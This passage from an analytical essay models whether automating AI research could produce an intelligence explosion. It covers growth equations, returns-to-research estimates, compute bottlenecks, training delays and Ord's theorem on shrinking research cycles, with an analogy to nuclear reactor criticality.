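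Ord's example of a case in between is f(A) = A log A. The growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as capability grows, so growth is super-exponential. But log A increases by the same amount each time A doubles, so the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Although these terms approach zero, their sum is infinite, so capability grows as the exponential of an exponential without becoming infinite in finite time.

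Such growth can still be extremely fast. Suppose A starts at 2 and first doubles after 4.5 months, as in the earlier example. Under this equation, A is squared every 4.5 months, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. After 18 months it has grown about 33,000-fold, compared with 1,900-fold for the curve that has a singularity at 19 months. That curve overtakes it only in the last week before the singularity. Whether an equation reaches infinity is therefore a poor guide to how much growth it produces over the range people will experience.

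Ord suggests that A log A might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes slightly more when there are more of them to learn from, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. The growth rate may stop rising if researchers duplicate one another's work or run out of easy ideas, while the singularity returns if the logarithm is raised to any power above 1. Ord thinks the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow if growth is continuous, but much wider if each round of research has a minimum length.

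Ord's other example is a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If this pattern continued, the growth rate and the level of intelligence would both be finite in every month, so the growth would never reach a singularity, even though it looks like the approach to one.

Because of cases like these, it matters how each author defines acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as a growth rate that rises with capability while outside inputs stay fixed. They note that acceleration at one moment need not last, because the responses that drive it can weaken. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Chan and colleagues use the term for any AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less, which doesn't require infinite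 growth.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets a stricter test. Acceleration is local if the growth rate rises with capability at the current level. It counts as an explosion only if each further 1 per cent of capability raises the growth rate by at least some fixed percentage, however high capability gets. This excludes temporary spurts and A log A, where the percentage response of the growth rate fades towards zero as capability rises. In Tadepalli's model, the same conditions produce both an explosion and a singularity. That an explosion leads to a singularity follows from the definition, because a growth rate that always responds by at least a fixed percentage eventually outpaces some positive power of A.

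Whether the blow-up condition holds depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, but researchers can measure f(A) only at the levels AI has already reached. Ord infers that these measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without a strong assumption about the form of the equation. The measurements are still evidence about whether progress is accelerating now.

### Where the equation has to stop

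Ord doubts that anyone working with these equations expects capability to become infinite. The 19-month example shows why they wouldn't. The 20th doubling, which takes capability past a million times its starting level, would last 19 hours. The 30th would last 78 minutes, and the 40th less than six minutes. Eventually, a new round of discoveries would have to take less time than a computer needs to test a single discovery.

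Chan and colleagues argue that infinite progress in a finite time is impossible because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. They also expect computational and physical limits to push returns down eventually, until ε is negative. Economists have tested these models against growth of a few per cent a year, so applying them to growth of 15 per cent a month and rising is already a long extrapolation.

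Burtsev models the end of acceleration by assuming that any one approach to AI has a limit. As capability nears the limit, further progress becomes harder and harder, while the feedback from better AI stays bounded. So the reproduction number must drop below 1 before capability reaches the limit, however far above 1 it was earlier. A new approach could move the limit and start another period of acceleration.

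Exponential growth also has to stop, and it usually turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. With hyperbolic growth, T* is best read as the latest possible date by which the equation must fail. Before then, some effect too small to include in the equation must have become large enough to change the outcome. Physicists treat singularities in their models in much the same way, as signs of where a theory stops applying.

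Even a large change in the limit on capability would barely change when AI reaches it. In the example, capability reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.7 months and a million times after 18.9, so misjudging the limit by a factor of a thousand shifts the predicted date by just over a month. However, the limit almost entirely determines how much AI improves before the equation fails.

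A few measures can go to infinity without anything impossible happening. Ord's example is the average time that a system works before making a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes, that time becomes infinite, but the share of tasks it gets right only rises to 100 per cent. Most changes of measure, however, don't change the date T*. Squaring the measure of capability halves ε and doubles the growth rate, so T* stays the same. Taking the logarithm doesn't change it either.

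The best-known hyperbola of this kind describes world population. In 1960, as Li and colleagues recount, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted it to one to two thousand years of data and found a singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Their curve corresponds to ε = 1, which means that doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate. This described the past reasonably well. The economist Michael Kremer later found that population growth rates had been roughly proportional to population over most of the last million years. But the growth rate peaked at about 2 per cent a year within a decade of the 1960 paper and has since fallen by more than half. When the predicted date arrived, the world population was a little over eight billion.

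## Whether better AI really raises the factor

The argument that AI research can cross the acceleration threshold has four premises:

1. Better AI adds effective research labour.
2. More research labour speeds up improvement.
3. The gain in speed outruns the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.
4. No other input, such as computing power for experiments, data or human judgement, holds research back.

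Few people deny that the first two are true to some extent. The dispute is mostly about how strong these effects are and whether they are strong enough to satisfy the third.

### The idea production function

Economists express the first three premises in an idea production function, an equation for how fast research adds to knowledge. Chan and colleagues use this version:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β).

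A is the quality of the software, and E is effective research labour, the number of researchers adjusted for their skill and speed. The returns to research labour, λ, is the percentage by which improvement speeds up when E rises by 1 per cent. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The other exponent, β, is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

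g = E^λ / A^β.

With the same researchers, every 1 per cent gain in A lowers the growth rate by β per cent. To keep the growth rate steady, a company with only human researchers has to keep hiring, and E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. That means λ times the growth rate of E must equal β times the growth rate of A, or

growth rate of A / growth rate of E = λ/β = r.

This is the returns ratio, r, which can be estimated from historical data. If software efficiency doubles every nine months while the number of researchers doubles every twelve months, r is 12/9, or about 1.33.

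Under full automation, AI models do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues assume that effective research labour is then proportional to software quality, so E = bA for some constant b. Substituting this into the production function gives

dA/dt = (bA)^λ × A^(1−β) = b^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

This is the growth equation with c = b^λ and ε = λ − β. Since λ = rβ, ε = β(r − 1), which is positive when r is above 1. The ratio r, measured while people did the research, therefore indicates whether progress will accelerate once AI does it, provided that λ and β don't change.

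Chan and colleagues average estimates for three subfields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These values give an r of about 1.39 and the ε of 0.39 used in the 19-month example.

### More researchers or better ones

The assumption that E is proportional to A is safest when A measures inference efficiency, which doubles when a model of the same ability needs half the computing to run. The same chips can then run twice as many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can already generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens per run of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's capacity would amount to roughly 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way and assume that expert-level models will cost no more to run than current ones.

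That last assumption may fail at first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers a model that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. But needing more thinking time at the start would lower b without changing ε, so progress would be slower but could still accelerate.

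If A measures training efficiency instead, a gain produces a more capable model, and it is much less clear how many extra researchers that is worth. Chan and colleagues assume proportionality here too but call the assumption potentially questionable. Tadepalli objects to counting researchers in interchangeable units, which would imply that a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If no such crowd could, a more capable model may add more research labour than proportionality implies.

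The calculation about copies applies to inference efficiency, but existing estimates of r for AI come from training efficiency, and nobody knows whether research effort brings similar returns in both.

There is also little direct evidence on E. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most existing data come from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much real work AI has taken over. OpenAI measured 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation in August 2026, but Li and colleagues point out that this is not an estimate of effective research labour.

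### What extra researchers achieve

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Tadepalli assumes that λ cannot exceed 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

The most likely explanation is that computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, so the gains attributed to researchers came partly from chips. Chan and colleagues warn that rising computing power may have biased estimates of r upwards. With a fixed stock of chips, the true r would be lower.

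Even if r is right, λ and β may be wrong. Historical growth rates are much more direct evidence for the ratio than for either number, and the speed of the acceleration depends on both. If λ were reduced to 1 and r stayed at 1.39, β would be 0.72 and ε would be 0.28. Progress would still accelerate, but the singularity in the 19-month example would come at about 26 months.

### Ideas get harder to find

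*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, is the best-known evidence against acceleration. It showed that, in fields from agriculture to computer chips, the same rate of progress has taken more and more research effort. Doubling the density of chips, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. AI research has also used up some easy gains. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

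The production function already allows for this, since any β above zero means that ideas get harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly they get harder to find. In an example by Eth and Davidson, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only when each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

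Computer chips show that r can be high even when research gets harder. Chip research became much harder, but chips improved faster still. Davidson estimated that r for computing hardware has historically been about 7, although this may be too high. The comparison makes AI look more promising than it should, however, because the hardware figure counts all research spending, including equipment. Chan and colleagues note that r is lower when only labour grows.

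For software, Eth and Davidson collect estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The central values are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called Boolean satisfiability problems. Adding improvements not included in these figures, such as better tools around a model, gives them a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2 to account for a fixed stock of hardware. Both adjustments are judgements, and the final range extends well below the threshold.

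The three estimates that Chan and colleagues average come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their central values for r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90 per cent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval lies entirely above 1. With β at 1.01, each doubling would take 21 per cent longer than the one before if r were 0.73, and less than half as long if r were 2.09. The historical data are therefore consistent with both slowing growth and very rapid acceleration.

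The intervals don't capture every source of error. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field, which is inaccurate if progress came from neighbouring fields that grew at a different pace. They say the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise.

The estimate of software progress matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because they take both efficiency and research inputs to be roughly tripling every year. But the estimates they review range from 2.5-fold growth a year, for the first stage of training large models, to tenfold for the whole process. If inputs triple, r is 0.8 at the lower rate and 2.1 at the higher one.

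### How long the returns have to last

An intelligence explosion requires r to be above 1 when AI takes over the research and to stay there. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that defenders of an intelligence explosion had given far too little evidence for the sustained growth it requires. Thorstad pointed to diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits, and to fields such as chess, where exponential growth in computing power had produced only roughly linear gains in performance. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues cite Thorstad in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

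Thorstad makes a good argument against indefinite growth, but a dangerous acceleration could be much shorter. The tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculate would require software to become roughly 360 times as efficient. Gains of that size have happened before. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. But the stock of chips grew enormously over the same period, so this doesn't show that a fixed stock would allow another such gain.

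Nobody knows how much room for improvement is left. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think the limit is only slightly above human level. They expect that training the first models that can automate AI research will take far more computation than a human brain performs as a person grows up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

The evidence of linear gains matters mainly for the training route, where a large gain in efficiency may produce only a slightly better researcher. It matters less for inference efficiency, because doubling that still gives twice as many copies. Whether those copies can use one another's work depends on λ.

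### Computing power for experiments

Testing research ideas takes computing power as well as labour. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how easily one can replace the other, which they measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, companies use σ per cent more computing power per researcher.

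Whitfill and Wu suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers while the stock of chips stays fixed. In the notation used here, their conditions for explosive growth are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight of computing in research effort |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

When σ is above 1, enough extra thought can make up for missing experiments, and the condition is the same as before. When σ is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers are added. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of humans could also produce an explosion.

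Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimate was 2.58. They then tried a second model, in which the useful input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. The cost of those experiments rose faster than wages, and the estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking cannot replace experiments.

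Neither result is conclusive. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the split between research and training only for OpenAI in 2024, when spending on research computing was a third of spending on training. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio itself is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite Josh You's estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year.

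Eth and Davidson had answered the general objection a few months earlier. More efficient training reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, choose more informative tests and stop failing experiments early. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing.

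These answers are weaker if experiments have to be close to the size of the largest models. Better algorithms then make the experiments and the largest models more efficient equally, so the company can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. Extrapolating from models a thousandth of the size would allow a thousand times as many useful experiments, but that gain would come only once. For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that ever smaller experiments were enough. Whether they can is the central uncertainty about computing power, and historical spending data provide little evidence about it.

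A bottleneck could also allow a large temporary acceleration. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson considers an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.83, which makes labour and computing mild complements. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, it would then double every four or five days.

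The stock of chips can also grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) includes a loop in which higher output pays for more research. The extra output from better AI could then pay for the chips used in further AI research, although building and equipping chip factories takes years.

### Data and uneven progress

Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress beyond 2028. Models can generate their own training material where they can check the results, as in mathematics and programming. AI research has some of this advantage, because an agent can test whether a change to a training method works. In biology, checking a result may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

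AI may also improve some parts of the research much more than others. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total computing needed falls only from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency not quite doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the less improved part uses most of the computing.

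### When AI does only part of the research

While people still do some of the work, doubling A may increase E by less than a factor of two. If a 1 per cent gain in A adds s per cent to effective research labour, the growth equation has ε = λs − β, which is positive only if s is greater than 1/r. If r is 1.39, s must exceed 0.72, so doubling A must raise effective research labour by at least 65 per cent.

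Tadepalli's model shows where s might come from. In the model, research consists of many tasks that partly depend on one another, and AI can do some share of them. If that share stays fixed, the human tasks eventually limit progress. With the degree of substitution between tasks that Tadepalli uses, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would raise research output about sixfold, and on 90 per cent of them about 370-fold. Partial automation could therefore make research much faster, but the acceleration would stop at the limit set by the human tasks.

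If the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking, the ceiling keeps rising, and acceleration can continue even if AI never takes over the last task. Tadepalli finds that this requires AI to become cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do and to learn new ones quickly enough. Lower running costs alone would leave progress limited by the tasks that still need people, and learning new tasks without them would spread the same computing power more thinly.

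Each requirement has its own returns ratio, and the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates. Tadepalli estimates a ratio of 3.45 for learning new tasks, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress keeps accelerating in 49 per cent of simulations that account for uncertainty in all the inputs. That share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training, so a serious computing bottleneck would reduce the 49 per cent.

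### How AI researchers divide

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

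Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Sceptics replied that these companies have an incentive to exaggerate, and some participants noted that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them. There were exceptions to this split, including a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work and a researcher at a leading company who expected the change to be gradual.

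Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to try, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field. A year later, AI agents had constructed a proof, cited by Genewein and colleagues, that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. But a computer can check a proof, whereas finding out whether a training method works at full scale may take months and a large share of a company's chips. Chan and colleagues report that AI can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will succeed, yet GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

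The interviews are poor evidence about the value of r. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random. They also told participants that an intelligence explosion meant AI developing better AI faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities", which mixes two growth laws. A participant who accepted or rejected that definition might have had either law in mind.

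## Why the length of each cycle decides between fast growth and finite-time growth

A reactor's growth rate, (k − 1)/τ, rises if the multiplication factor, k, increases or the generation time, τ, decreases. The growth equation with ε represents only the combined effect of these changes.

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the multiplication factor k and the generation time separately. A rising k can make growth faster than any exponential, but capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks.

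### Ord's theorem

Let Aₙ be capability after n rounds of research, and Tₙ the length of the nth round. Each round adds a finite gain when it ends. Capability then reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

- the round lengths T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum;
- Aₙ eventually passes every finite level as n increases.

Capability grows past every finite level by a finite date if and only if the round lengths have a finite sum and capability has no ceiling. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many rounds have ended by any given date, and their finite gains add up to a finite amount. If the sum is finite but capability has a ceiling, capability also stays finite. If the sum is finite and there is no ceiling, infinitely many rounds end before a finite date, and together they take capability past every finite level.

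The proof hardly depends on the size of the gains. If every round takes at least a day, at most 365 rounds fit into a year, so no gain per round, however large, produces a singularity.

Round lengths can shrink towards zero without producing finite-time growth, because their sum can still be infinite. This happens with rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year, and so on. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the sum is finite, at about 100 years.

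### A rising k against a shrinking cycle

Suppose each round takes six months and squares capability. If capability starts at 2, it exceeds 4 billion after two and a half years. The multiplication factor is 2 in the first round, then 4, 16 and 256 in the next three. Growth is a double exponential, as in the A log A case. Capability is still finite after five years because only ten rounds have taken place.

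Now suppose each round adds just 2 units but takes half as long as the round before: six months, three months, six weeks and so on. Capability starts again at 2 and goes to 4, 6, 8 and 10, so k falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1.33 and heads towards 1. But the round lengths add up to 12 months, so capability reaches infinity at the end of the year.

The process with the falling k has the singularity, but it is much less impressive than the squaring process over any range that could really occur. It needs 49 rounds to reach a capability of 100, and the last would take 56 billionths of a second. The squaring process passes 100 after 18 months, with no round shorter than six months.

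Doubling times can shrink even when growth is not heading for a singularity. In the squaring process, capability doubles once in the first six months, twice in the next six and four times in the six after that. The average doubling time falls from six months to three to one and a half, as it would on the way to a singularity. But each round also contains twice as many doublings as the last, so it still takes six months. This is why Ord wants companies to track generation times as well as the pace of progress.

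### Where the continuous equation goes wrong

The continuous growth equation assumes that every gain speeds up research immediately. Feedback usually takes longer. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to cross the gap. Those steps are short enough to ignore, but in AI research each step may last for months.

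Treating the rounds as continuous growth causes a large error when capability grows a lot within one round. With ε = 1, time measured in rounds and the constant set to 1, the continuous equation is dA/dt = A². If A starts at 1 in this equation, it reaches infinity at time 1, before the first improved model has done any research. If the gain of A² instead arrives only at the end of each round, capability is 2 at time 1, then 6, 42 and 1,806 after the next three rounds.

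The 19-month example has the same weakness. If one trip round the loop takes three months, the third doubling, which takes only 2.6 months, would have to finish before improvements made at its start could feed back into the research. From about the eighth month, the curve therefore requires a loop shorter than three months.

Once rounds have a minimum length, Ord points out, every kind of super-exponential growth stays finite at every date.

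### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

In the best-known model with a shrinking cycle, AIs design the chips they run on, as Yudkowsky's imaginary engineers do. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

Ord credits this model to Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, but Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a less tidy version. In his equations the researchers become more numerous, and they do not think any faster. Let S be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human community alone counting as 1. Let p be the computing power that a dollar buys. Then

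dS/dt = R × p and d(ln p)/dt = a × S.

The first equation describes a company or government that spends money on artificial researchers at a steady rate, R, and gets more of them per dollar as computing becomes cheaper. In the second, computing becomes cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set a to 0.173, so that the human community alone would double p every four years. Once the artificial researchers match the human ones, the doubling takes two years. If S and p both start at 1, the two equations combine into

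dS/dt = a(S² − 1)/2 + R.

The S² term produces a singularity for any positive budget. Solomonoff calculated that it would arrive after 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Solving his equation gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. With a hundredth of the spending, the singularity takes less than five times as long to arrive.

Solomonoff thought the 11-year case might begin around 2025, about forty years after he wrote. He did not expect growth to become infinite, but he wrote that the scientific community could probably grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

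His version makes a stronger assumption than the simpler one. Researchers who think faster shorten every step they carry out themselves, whereas extra researchers shorten only the steps they can divide among them. A chip factory takes just as long to build whether a thousand engineers designed it or a million.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates a "speed explosion", which he traces to Solomonoff, from the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described, and either could happen without the other. He also combines them in an example where each machine needs two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Infinitely many generations then fit into four calendar years, and intelligence passes every finite level. Ord's theorem shows that the doubling of speed alone sets the four-year limit, so replacing the 10 per cent with 1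 per cent would leave the date unchanged.

Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would stop the series somewhere. Yudkowsky had published the two-year series in a 1996 essay, but in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998) he called it an illustration of positive feedback and said that nothing justified continuing the doublings for ever.

The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how much faster each generation has to be to produce a singularity. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he assumed that computers produce all new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed. If each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing speed, the result is a singularity. Moravec judged this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He still found a singularity when speed grew only with the square of knowledge, but when speed grew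 in direct proportion to knowledge, growth was only exponential.

Each round adds one unit of knowledge. If the first round takes two years and the nth takes 1/n² times as long, infinitely many rounds fit into 3.3 years. If the nth round instead takes 1/n times as long as the first, a thousand rounds take 15 years, and no finite time is enough for all of them.

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) looked for the exact border between fast growth and finite-time growth. At that border he found the kind of growth that Ord later illustrated with A log A. A singularity therefore requires far less than a doubling of speed in every generation. But even the weakest speed-up that produces one needs rounds that can become arbitrarily short.

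Some growth economists reject any model with a singularity because infinite knowledge is impossible. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, considers this too strict, because such a model can still describe near-future growth well. These models may well fail in the end because each round has a minimum length.

### What a fixed delay does

Li and colleagues reach a similar result without dividing research into rounds. In their model, an improvement speeds up research only after a deployment delay, D. The difficulty of finding new ideas depends on capability now, while effective research labour depends on capability D months ago:

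dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × A(t − D)^λ.

Writing B for A^β turns this into

dB/dt = βc × B(t − D)^r,

where r is the returns ratio, λ/β. Current capability has dropped out of the right-hand side. During the first D months, the growth of B depends only on what happened before the start, which is finite, so B is finite at the end of them. The next D months depend only on those, and so on indefinitely. A singularity is therefore impossible for any fixed delay, even a delay of one second, and for any r.

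If r is above 1, growth is still super-exponential. In the long run, the logarithm of capability grows by a factor of r in every period of length D. With r = 1.386 and a delay D of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months, which means capability is squared in that time.

That pace takes a while to develop. In one of their examples, growth starts at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. Without a delay, the singularity comes after 16.65 months. With a three-month delay, solving the equation numerically gives only about a tenfold gain by then, less than the thirteenfold gain from steady exponential growth. The delayed curve overtakes the steady one at around month 21, and by month 30 it has reached about 330 times the starting level, compared with 100 times for steady growth. The start is slow partly because the example assumes capability was constant beforehand,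 so research labour in the first three months gains nothing from past improvements.

The theorem covers only loops in which all the feedback passes through the delay. As Li and colleagues note, it does not apply if some improvements speed up research immediately. It also does not apply if the delay gets shorter. Ord shows that a delay that shrinks towards zero fast enough can restore the singularity.

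### Training runs and delayed neutrons

The time needed to train and deploy a new model slows AI self-improvement, much as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in the Chicago pile. Delayed neutrons made the pile's growth far slower but left it exponential. In AI research above the acceleration threshold, a fixed delay slows growth and also prevents it from becoming infinite in a finite time.

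AI research can shorten its own delays, whereas a chain reaction does not make fission fragments release their neutrons any sooner. If a new method doubles training efficiency, a company can train a better model in the same time, train an equally good one in half the time, or split the gain between the two. Suppose efficiency doubles in every round and the company splits each doubling equally, dividing the length of the run by √2 and leaving a 41 per cent efficiency gain to improve the model. A 100-day run is then followed by runs of about 71, 50 and 35 days. If this continued forever, all the runs together would take about 341 days.

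Both of Ord's conditions would then hold, provided the research behind each doubling sped up just as quickly and efficiency had no limit. Eth and Davidson considered a loop of this kind, but according to Ord, they did not suggest that the improvements could go on indefinitely.

A long training run would still slow the early stages considerably. Davidson (2025), in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared simulated software explosions with and without retraining. When the initial run took 100 days, retraining made the explosion last about three times as long, and more than ten months unless the parameters were very extreme. When the initial run took 30 days, the explosion lasted about twice as long, and more than seven months. Forethought published this as a rough research note and was less confident in it than in its other work,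 so the figures are best taken as orders of magnitude.

An AI can improve AI systems without training a new model from scratch, by rewriting the software that lets a model use tools or by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it a little further. These quick improvements resemble prompt neutrons. A reactor stops depending on its delayed neutrons once prompt neutrons can sustain the chain reaction alone. Similarly, AI research would stop depending on long training runs if quick improvements could sustain the acceleration alone. Ord doubts that they could, because the software around a model is only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that kept redesigning it while the model stayed fixed might make some progress, but the gains would probably run out soon.

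### What could stop cycles from shrinking

In Ord's examples of loops in AI research, redesigning the software around a model takes seconds, finding a better way to train models from scratch takes months, and developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips, takes decades. He expects AI to shorten many of these loops substantially but thinks it very unlikely that the length of any useful loop can approach zero.

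A round takes at least as long as the steps that must happen in sequence, added together. Training adjusts a model in many small steps, each starting from the result of the last. Testing a new chip design requires manufacturing the chip, and a new manufacturing method may first require new machines. Faster thinking shortens the planning and analysis between these steps, but each step that is hard to shorten adds to the minimum length of a round.

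Even a short minimum round length prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose each round doubles capability and the first takes 100 days. Five of those days are fixed, and AI halves the other 95 with each new round. If all 100 days could be halved this way, capability would become infinite on day 200. With five days fixed, ten doublings take about 240 days and twenty take about 290. From then on, capability doubles about every five days, twenty times as fast as at the start.

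### From human speed to machine speed

Ord considers a path roughly like this quite plausible. While people do the research, capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential. The growth rate rises more slowly as rounds approach their minimum length, and capability then grows exponentially again under fully automated research, much faster than when people did the work. Eventually, capability levels off near a ceiling.

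Once rounds reach their minimum length, growth is a fast exponential only if each round multiplies capability by the same factor. If each round adds only a fixed amount, growth is linear. If k keeps rising with capability, growth stays super-exponential, as in the squaring example. An ε of 0.39 would have this effect if it persisted. The dispute over how quickly ideas get harder to find therefore matters just as much after rounds stop shrinking.

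The ceiling may be far below the limits of intelligence. Silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows, and neural networks far short of the best possible algorithms. Training data may also lack information a model needs, such as knowledge people have never put into words. Different intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels.

Ord does not find any of this reassuring. Suppose AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, so that the growth curve kept its shape but each stage arrived in a tenth of the time. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance, unless their own work sped up too. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lead by what used to be two and a half years of progress.

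## Crossing the threshold: set from outside in a reactor, reached from within in AI research

Reactor operators can tell when they are approaching k = 1 because they have a small, steady supply of neutrons that doesn't depend on the chain reaction, and they can stop between steps and wait for the neutron count to settle. AI research has neither, and it could cross its acceleration threshold, where progress starts to speed itself up, without anyone taking an unusual step.

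### Counting neutrons on the way to k = 1

Even a shut-down reactor contains a few neutrons, because some nuclei split or decay without being hit. When k is below 1, the chain reaction multiplies these source neutrons. *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993), part of the US Department of Energy's training handbook, gives an example in which k is 0.6 and the source supplies 100 neutrons per generation. Each batch of 100 leads to 60 neutrons in the next generation, then 36, then 22, while new batches keep arriving. The total goes from 100 to 160 to 196 and levels off at 250.

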